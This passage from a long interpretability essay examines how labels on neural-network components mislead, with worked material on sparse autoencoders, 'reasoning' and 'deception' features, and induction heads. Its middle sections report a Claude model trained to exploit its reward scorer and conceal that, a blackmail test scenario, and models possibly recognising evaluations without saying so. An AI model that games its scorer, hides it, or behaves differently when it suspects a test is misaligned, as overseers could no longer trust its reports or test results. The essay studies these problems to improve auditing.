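Before fine-tuning, the component is working properly by the historical standard, because training kept it for helping to predict what people write, and it still does that. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* gives a historical account of word vectors, on which they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. If we extend this account to our component, it represents that people often go on to say "ten percent" here, which is true. So the component hasn't misrepresented anything, even though the chatbot's answer is false. This suggests that the company should change the training rather than look for a broken part. It could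 fine-tune the model on accurate answers or remove misconceptions from the training text, although a model that had never read any misconceptions might not recognize one when a user repeats it.

If a component counts as wrong when it causes bad predictions, the verdict depends on what we take the model to be predicting. The model predicts ordinary text well. But suppose someone asks what a brain scan would show, and the active component leads the model to answer that nine-tenths of the brain would be inactive. That is a wrong prediction about scans. The company would then have to correct everything the model infers from the misconception, not just train it to avoid the phrase "ten percent". It could test the repair with follow-up questions about scans and brain injuries.

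Before fine-tuning, the component makes truthful answers less likely, so under the deployment standard, predicting misconceptions is not one of its functions. If it has no other function, we can't say that it is malfunctioning, even though the chatbot is failing at its task. Ablation is the obvious repair for a part that does only harm, and it reduces false answers from 80 to 50 percent. Someone who knew why training had kept the component could do better. Its activity reliably indicates that a misconception is coming, so later layers could use it to avoid the false answer. In the example, fine-tuning makes them do this, which reduces false answers to 5 percent.

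After fine-tuning, the historical and deployment standards largely agree. Training has favored the component's contribution to accurate answers, so its recent-history function is to signal misconceptions. The company's purpose gives it the same function. Anyone who labeled the component "causes false answers" before fine-tuning and deleted it afterwards would raise the rate of false answers from 5 to 50 percent.

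The component can now also be wrong by both standards. Suppose it becomes active when someone asks whether bananas are slightly radioactive. They are, but the claim sounds like a myth, and the chatbot denies it. The component has signaled a misconception where there was none, and the company should add strange but true statements to the fine-tuning data. If the chatbot instead repeats the ten percent myth while the component is active, the component is right, and the engineers should look at how later layers use its output.

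Fine-tuning raises the loss on ordinary text from 0.50 to 2.41, as the first column of the table shows. A novelist who uses the same chatbot to write dialogue for a character with popular but mistaken beliefs will find it worse than before. By the novelist's standard, the original weight of 1.39 was correct and fine-tuning made it wrong.

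## When labels mislead claims about what a model is thinking

A component can be useful even if its label misleads people. Suppose an engineer sees that a direction labeled "honesty" was active while a chatbot answered a question, and concludes that the chatbot was trying to tell the truth. The label may be based only on a few text excerpts that contain the word "honest". She has to make several inferences to get from those excerpts to a conclusion about what the model was thinking, and each can go wrong in a different way.

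### From a good score to something learned

If a label predicts a component's activity well, it is tempting to conclude that the network learned whatever the label describes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by labeling networks that had learned little or nothing. They took Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the ordinary model and of four altered versions:

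- *Step 0*: the model's weights before any training.
- *Fully randomized*: random numbers in place of every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- *Randomized except for embeddings*: the same, but with the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output.
- *Control*: the trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector.

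A language model labeled 100 directions sampled from each autoencoder. Each label's fuzzing score is the probability that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomized networks did relatively worse in the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

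Random weights still turn the same word into much the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. In two cases, the meaning in the direction's label came from the language model that wrote it. At step 0, one direction in the largest model was active on the word "papers". Its label described documents such as academic papers and court filings, although the top examples included abrasive papers. In a fully randomized network, a direction for "Christian" received a label that mentioned religion, though two of its three top examples were about Hans Christian Andersen.

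Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may supply the structure that autoencoders find. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few nonzero entries and D holds one direction for each entry. A layer of random weights W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z

An autoencoder may still recover the list z, which has not changed even though the directions have. Random layers may also make activations sparser, and the researchers do not establish which effect matters more.

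They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each direction, let p_t be the share of its activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

which is 0 for a direction active only on "papers" and 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized ones it tended to be lower and did not rise. The control had high entropy too, because its activity was close to noise, so high entropy alone proves nothing. What set the trained network apart was that some of its directions were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

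Labels often correctly described what directions in the random networks responded to. The "papers" direction, for example, did respond to "papers". But at step 0, only the autoencoder's own training had shaped this direction. A reader should suspect that a label is misleading in this way when it names a concept and nearly all the top examples contain the same word. Running the whole labeling procedure on a randomized copy of the network tests for this. If the labels score as well there, the score is no evidence that training the network produced the response. Heap and colleagues studied one family of models, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

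### From the words of reasoning to reasoning

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. To find the components involved, researchers compare activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text, and call the directions along which they differ most "reasoning features". But reasoning text also uses words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often.

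Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the 100 highest-ranked directions in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning text. They ranked directions by

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

where each passage counts by its highest activation and s is the pooled standard deviation. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most excited each direction into ordinary web text, and calculated d again for the text with and without the insertions.

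Between 45 and 90 percent of the directions responded, depending on the combination. These percentages count effects as small as 0.2, and the researchers used the strongest effect from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes small effects easier to find. Still, in the 14 combinations they report most fully, 44 percent of the directions had an effect of at least 0.8, which is large by the usual convention.

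They also tested 248 of the remaining directions by using Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to generate hypotheses about what each direction might detect and to write counterexamples, in up to ten rounds. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but raised the direction's activation above half its maximum on reasoning text. One example is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue". Others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but lowered the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 directions met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

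Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might favor cues over reasoning. The penalty that keeps its lists short shrinks every strength x to

z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "wait" contributes a strength of 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning, which varies from one passage to the next, is spread over 100 directions, with strengths that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two parts are equally large in total squared strength. If λ/2 is 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8 and keeps 64 percent of its squared strength. About 95 percent of the other strengths become zero, and together they keep about 1 percent. This is an idealized model and leaves out how autoencoders actually train, but it shows how a direction for "wait" could survive when the reasoning around it does not.

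The counterexamples show that these directions respond to things other than reasoning and fail to respond to some reasoning. They don't strictly rule out a direction that represents reasoning, because the response to the coffee machine could be an error. But we would need evidence to call it an error, such as evidence that training favored the direction for tracking reasoning and not for predicting "okay". The experiments also recorded activations while models read short passages that someone else had written, and a component that was inactive then could still take part when the model solves a problem itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many directions, in which case no single direction would pass the tests.

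This error is likely whenever researchers choose a component because it separates two collections of text that also differ in wording. To avoid it, they can test the component on text that has the wording typical of reasoning but contains no reasoning, and on reasoning written without that wording. In its ICML conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* calls for stronger causal tests before anyone claims that a single direction represents reasoning.

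### Coffee, coffins and shared labels

Simpler labels can fail in the same way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce well-known results from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Much of the reproduction worked. A direction labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to espresso and to coffee in German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favorite drink.

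Another direction, labeled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". It seems to track the token "coff". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it normally continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the direction, it wrote about a casket instead. This is a good test because the subject stayed the same and only the word changed. A direction labeled "Morocco" similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals".

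One well-chosen word was enough to expose each mistake. Such a word is worth looking for whenever the examples behind a label share a string of letters as well as a subject. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results don't show how common these mistakes are.

They also found three directions in different layers that were all labeled "references to coffee" but responded differently to the same text and had different effects on the output. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied this problem in a public collection of 722 hand-labeled directions. The collection had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the directions shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 directions across two models.

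McCann measures how well the labels identify components by

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where N is the number of components and n_a is the number with label a. For this collection, I is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits. Someone who has read a label is on average still as uncertain as if choosing among about seven equally likely components.

Ordinary scores measure how well a label predicts one component's activity, so they can't show whether the label fits other components equally well. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to check this. A program finds two components with similar activity, then picks some texts that activate only the first and some that activate only the second. A language model judges which text better fits the first component's label. If the label "plural nouns" describes both components equally well, it scores about 0.5, the same as guessing, even if it predicts the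 activity of each one well.

A shared label can still be correct. All 101 directions may respond to plural nouns, just as millions of cells are correctly labeled "muscle cell". Shared labels become a problem when someone writes "*the* deception feature was silent", which is reassuring only if there is just one deception feature. The 82 percent figure probably overstates how often labels coincide in general, because the collection concentrates on a few grammatical subjects. McCann expects automated labels to overlap even more but did not test any.

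### From the training objective to the parts

Some arguments skip the components and start from what training rewarded. One says that developers trained a model only to predict text, so it represents only text. For a language model, the loss is

L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(next token | earlier tokens)

The loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. Suppose a text reads "Ann put five coins in a jar and took two out. The jar now holds". A component that subtracts would help predict "three", but so would a large store of memorized sentences. The objective doesn't determine which of these a network has. Similarly, InceptionV1 developed curve detectors although nobody trained it to find curves.

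A model's components don't have to represent anything in the text or in the world the text describes. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and a reader can understand it only by understanding the program.

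Some evidence that seems to refute the "only text" argument supports a weaker conclusion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations carried information about the rhyme "rabbit". When the researchers changed this information to suggest a mouse, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The model was therefore doing more than working out the next word. But "rabbit" was still a word it was going to write, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents the animal.

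The opposite argument infers too much from a richer training goal. Training a chatbot to be honest does not show that the component active when it gives honest answers is an honesty feature. One problem is that the chatbot may have no such feature. The DeepMind researcher's essay borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a chess program moves its knights correctly although no part of it contains an explicit rule for knights. A chatbot could likewise be honest because of many small habits.

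Even when researchers know exactly what training rewarded, they may not find a matching component. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this model with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. They found directions for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. Earlier researchers had found such a direction near the middle of the network, but not in later layers. So whether researchers find a feature for a given concept can depend on which layer they examine and what text they used to train the autoencoder.

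*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to support this kind of inference with evidence. The researchers studied a version of Llama fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They looked for directions that were active around ten words typical of reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", inspected each direction by hand, and judged 46 to be reasoning features. Amplifying the most successful one raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, or four more problems out of 30. The researchers chose directions for full testing partly by how much each improved results on another mathematics benchmark, so some of the gains reported on that benchmark may be luck.

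They also checked when the 46 directions appeared. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued training it with the fine-tuned model, with reasoning text, or with both. They counted a direction as present if the autoencoder contained a very similar one. With ordinary text, none of the 46 were present for either model. With reasoning text, 4 percent were present for the original model and 51 or 60 percent for the fine-tuned model, depending on whether they switched the model or the text first.

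This is evidence that fine-tuning produced or greatly altered many of these directions. But fine-tuning also taught the model to write text full of "perhaps" and "wait". A direction that merely helped to predict those words would appear at the same stage, and Galichin and colleagues chose directions that were active around such words. Ma and colleagues tested the same autoencoder but chose directions differently, so their counterexamples don't directly refute the claims about these 46 directions. When they amplified three directions in another model, none improved its scores, and one cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent.

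A claim about what a model is thinking deserves suspicion when it rests on the training goal and a component's label, with no experiment on the component. For a supposed honesty feature, researchers could check whether it existed before the honesty training. They could then retrain the model on data in which honest answers no longer come with their usual wording, and see whether the feature tracks the honesty or the wording.

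### Three readings of "deception feature"

When researchers label a component "deception", they may mean that it responds to text about deception, that it is active when the model itself deceives someone, or that it causes the deceiving. Suppose a model sometimes misreports a result to a user, and the researchers know that it had computed the correct one. Components that fit only one of these descriptions would behave differently:

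| Component | Model summarizes a novel about a con artist | Model misreports a result | Researchers ablate the component during the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to text about deception | Active | Silent, unless the conversation mentions deceit | The model still misreports |
| Marks the model's own deceiving | Silent | Active | The model still misreports |
| Causes the deceiving | Active or silent | Active | The model reports correctly |

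Top examples from ordinary text can support only the first reading, because researchers don't check whether the model is deceiving anyone in those experiments. To support the second, they also need cases where the model is honestly mistaken, since a component might be active whenever an answer is false. To support the third, they need an intervention that stops the misreport without harming the model's other abilities.

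A *natural language autoencoder* makes this harder to keep straight because it produces whole sentences about the model's activations. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation z in words. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the words and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

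Reducing this error does not require an explanation to be true. Before the main training, the researchers also taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point, and they say this prompt is deliberately leading. So if an explanation describes the model as suspecting or planning something, that verb may come from the verbalizer's training.

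One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how to interpret such wording. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the answer appeared, not at earlier tokens. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

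The order of computation supports the researchers' account. A language model chooses each token from the activations at earlier positions, so activity that first appears at the answer can't have caused the model to choose that answer. The method reads only one layer, though, so something it missed might still have played a part. The researchers also traced which components influenced the output and found that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and relied more on this than on the tool's result. A label of "deception" might fit the second reading but not the third.

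### Claims that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in staged situations, but the results are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. A model might recognize a test without writing anything about it, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unverbalized evaluation awareness. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model declined, and its written reasoning in the transcript they present showed no suspicion. But one explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

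The researchers couldn't check this against the model's actual belief, so they looked for changes in the right direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any one of the 50 explanations indicated awareness. With 50 chances, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of transcripts, so comparison with ordinary use is essential. They made three comparisons:

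- Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, they flagged 4 percent. They flagged more than 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.
- Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic left the measure equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

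This is good evidence that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use even when the model writes nothing about it, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Both flagged programming transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to the topic of a conversation as well as to the model's own situation. The researchers derived the added direction from prompts stating that the model is being tested, so it may also represent the topic of testing. Making a prompt more realistic removes the features of a typical test question, which would lower the measure even if the model only recognized a style of writing. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having the model review a transcript of another model being tested, which would keep the topic the same but give the model no reason to think it was being tested itself. To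 show that a suspicion of being tested affects the model's behavior, they would also have to change the suspicion and see whether the behavior changes.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a check of what the model wrote, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the sentences where the model mentioned being tested. Even explanations of tokens right beside those sentences did not indicate awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

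The explanations also contain *confabulations*, claims about the text that are plainly false. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually made the rebuilt vector less accurate than removing a false one did, but not reliably enough to test any single claim this way.

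All of these checks concern claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. The rules of thumb may not apply to claims like "the model suspects a test", which nobody can check that way. Repetition is a poor guide to whether a claim is true if the verbalizer makes the same mistake at every token.

### When "it's only a hypothesis" is a good defense

Defenders of labeling can reply that they never made the claim being criticized. Ronge and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic have suggested treating automated labels only as hypotheses about what a component might correspond to. Ma and colleagues recommend the same for directions that correlate with reasoning. In the rigged calculator case, researchers used the explanations to identify a possible mechanism, then tested it by another method.

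The defense holds when someone tests a label before relying on it and a wrong label only wastes time. For example, an investigator who wants to know why a chatbot behaved strangely can test ten wrong labels and lose only an afternoon.

Labels mislead when people use them as premises without testing them. Suppose a company monitors every direction labeled "deception" and reports that few were active last month as evidence that its model is honest. The company is assuming that all of those labels are correct and that no relevant direction is missing or has another label. The autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues used contain about a million directions across 32 layers, far more than anyone will test by hand. The Claude model trained to exploit its scoring system shows that an autoencoder can also lack a direction for what an auditor is looking for.

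A hypothesis must also be specific enough that an experiment could refute it. In one of the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied, a direction active on the letters "lat" received a label that began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". That label is too vague for any experiment to refute. A useful label would come with a prediction, such as "active on coffee but not on coffin".

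### Which mistakes came from assuming a history?

| Mistake | Did it assume a history? | Would checking the history have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a high label score as a sign of learning | Yes | Yes, by labeling the network at step 0 |
| Taking a response to "wait" for reasoning | Not necessarily | Not from the date it appeared; perhaps from which training examples shaped it |
| Taking "coff" for coffee | No | Unlikely, and one test word is quicker |
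| Treating components with the same label as one | No | Only if their histories happened to differ |
| "Trained only to predict text, so it represents only text" | Yes | Perhaps, but experiments on the finished model are more direct |
| "Trained to be honest, so this is its honesty feature" | Yes | Sometimes, for example if the component existed before the honesty training |
| Taking the word "deception" in a label for deceiving | No | No, it takes controlled comparisons and interventions |

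The people who assumed a history mostly inferred it from the training goal or the finished network, without looking at any record of training. Someone who assumes that class-selective neurons in early layers must be useful because training produced them also skips the record, and those neurons may just be left over from earlier in training. But a record can also give false confidence. Galichin and colleagues checked when their directions appeared, and the timing was compatible with the directions representing either reasoning or words that go with reasoning.

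Checking the training history was most useful in a case where the label was roughly right. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of the activations referred to that language long before the model used it, as if the model had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. They suspected faulty training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An engineer who relied only on the label might have tried to make the model treat its users as English speakers. The training records pointed to a better fix, which was to correct the data.

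## Labeling one mechanism from training to final model: induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" once, the head makes the model more likely to write "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Researchers have followed these heads from random weights to finished models, removed them, discouraged them from forming and built them by hand. This makes induction heads a good test of how well a label can be supported.

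### Two heads that complete a pattern

Suppose a text begins A B C D A, where each letter stands for a token. The model should predict B, because B followed A earlier. To do this, an attention head must find the position just after the earlier A, but the B at that position initially carries no information about the token before it. A previous-token head adds this information at each position by attending to the token before. The induction head, in a later layer, then attends to the position marked "after A" and copies the token there.

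| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after D" |
| Induction head's attention from position 5 | 2% | 93% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An attention head gives each position j a score s_j for how well it matches, and turns the scores into shares of attention:

attention to j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

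The last row of the table uses a score of 4 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose also that the vocabulary contains only these four letters, that the rest of the model gives them equal probability, and that the head raises each token's output score by five times the attention the token receives. The same formula turns output scores into probabilities, so B's probability rises from 25 to 97 percent.

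Ablating the induction head returns B's probability to 25 percent. Ablating the previous-token head lowers it further, to 17 percent, because the induction head then finds no match and spreads its attention evenly, which promotes A because A occurs twice. Someone who ablated one head at a time could easily conclude that the previous-token head does the copying.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on random tokens that repeat. It must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and it must make the model more likely to output that token, which they call copying. For n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, the prefix-matching score is

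score = average over i of A(n+i → i+1)

where A(n+i → i+1) is the share of attention that position i+1 receives when the model processes position n+i. Random tokens make this a strict test of the head's response, since no memorized phrase could help. The score leaves out copying, though, and a high score doesn't establish that the model relies on the head when it reads ordinary text.

### An abrupt change early in training

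Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to do better on later text without any change in its weights. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models with nothing but attention to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model and about 15 of each large one. Their measure was

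in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

averaged over many texts. Later papers usually subtract the other way round, so that a higher score is better. By that convention, the score was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 is 1.49.

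Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models that developed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

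The timing alone doesn't establish that the heads caused the improvement. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head compares what it is looking for with a vector at each position, called a key. In the altered models, each head could blend a position's key with the one before:

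new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Training sets α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a single head can find the token after A without help from another head. One-layer models with the change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

They also ablated heads one at a time in the small models, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that ablating heads in a finished model could not show that the formation of induction heads caused in-context learning to develop, so the change of architecture was also needed.

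Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning differently across models. They considered it strong and causal for small attention-only models. For small models that also have ordinary neurons, they rated the causal evidence as medium, because attention and neurons may interact. They had no ablations of the large models, so the evidence there was correlational. They also thought the case was firmer for the moment of the abrupt change than for the end of training, since other mechanisms could take over while the score stayed the same.

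Theory has begun to explain when the heads appear. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that movement along just three directions in weight space accounts for an induction head's emergence. The time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so for long contexts, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time.

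### Training without a reward for copying

One way to test whether training selects these heads *for* copying is to remove the benefit of copying and train again. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with a billion-parameter model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair, which was 31.7 percent of the training text. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss.

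After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the altered model. A control model, for which the researchers left out equally many tokens at random, reached 93.5 percent. At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while only one head in the altered model did.

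This is much better evidence that training selected for copying than the timing of the heads' appearance is, because the control rules out the smaller amount of training signal as the cause. However, a neutral test would have made copying neither help nor harm, and this experiment made it harmful. Once the repeated pairs no longer count toward the loss, simple copying would act only where a different token follows, which raises the loss.

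The altered model still did some prefix matching, but six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the token they attended to *less* likely, so they weren't induction heads by Olsson's definition. The random starting weights may account for part of the remaining prefix matching. When Şahin and colleagues supplied an untrained model with activations that contained previous-token information, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among those with the highest scores at the end of ordinary training. So training may have favored copying, and the starting weights may have influenced which heads came to do it.

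### Which heads matter in trained models

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the latter, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer fit the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's function-vector score is

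P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier studies had found. But induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and some of these heads scored high on both. When they left the top 2 percent of function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still reduced accuracy considerably.

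In models above 345 million parameters, though, induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score. Both findings can be right, because the score and few-shot accuracy measure different capacities. Şahin and colleagues later tracked the score only on tokens that copying could not predict. On those tokens, the score no longer rose suddenly, and it did not differ significantly between the ordinary model and the altered one. So the rise that Olsson and colleagues observed was probably mostly a rise in copying. Labeling a head "for in-context learning" does not specify which capacity it supports.

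Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They propose that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that the induction score falls only because their attention now serves several purposes.

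The stepping-stone idea implies that a model with few induction heads should have trouble developing function-vector heads. Şahin's altered model comes close to testing this. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the researchers also kept the right answer from appearing among the examples, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks. This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need strong induction heads first. It doesn't rule out that weak ones help, because the altered model had some, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind. It also doesn't change the history of the heads in Pythia, since a head can have begun as an induction head even if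 the model could have developed its later ability some other way.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) confirms the ablation results in three other models with a reference size of 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one began with four layers and grew by duplicating layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for the in-context learning score. But ablating many induction heads lowered both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The size of a head's contribution in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even when the same label fits both heads.

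In the grown model, some heads literally descend from earlier ones, because the training program duplicated whole layers. Of the twelve strongest induction heads at the end, ten descended from two heads that already had high scores before the first duplication. This partly resembles the copying in Millikan's account of function. But the program duplicated useful and useless heads alike, so a head's copying of text didn't cause its duplication. Any selection came from gradient descent before and after duplication.

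### What happens as training goes on

A head may also lose its role without changing much. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the first sign that this might happen. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth that the network had to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and at least one of the eight was always the same kind as the ninth. The network could therefore look up the label in the sequence or remember it from training.

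To see which it did, they gave characters new labels at random, so that only looking them up would work. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. The ability to look up labels faded in models of every depth they tried, though a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it. They didn't test language models. Kapl and colleagues have since reproduced the fading on the same kind of data, and found it less pronounced in grown and looped models than in an ordinary model of the same depth.

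*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens inside a two-layer version of this network. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, and a test sequence swaps the two labels. Midway through training, the network outputs 25 for X, the label given in the sequence. Later it outputs 24, the label it learned in training, although this still depends on 24 appearing somewhere in the sequence.

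The weights of the second-layer induction heads hardly change during this switch. In the first layer, heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the network's behavior barely changed at any stage after the heads had formed. When they held the first layer at its weights from one checkpoint, the behavior stopped changing over training. So the second-layer heads took on a different role because their input changed, and comparing only their weights across checkpoints would not have revealed this.

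Further training can also leave induction heads in place. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter language model on English text. They then replaced everything tied to its vocabulary and trained it again on new English text, three times over. The induction heads ended up in nearly the same positions every time. But when they started three separate runs from the same random weights, the runs had no induction head in common. This result fits poorly with Şahin's evidence that starting weights influence where the heads form, though the three runs also used different vocabularies and different random token vectors.

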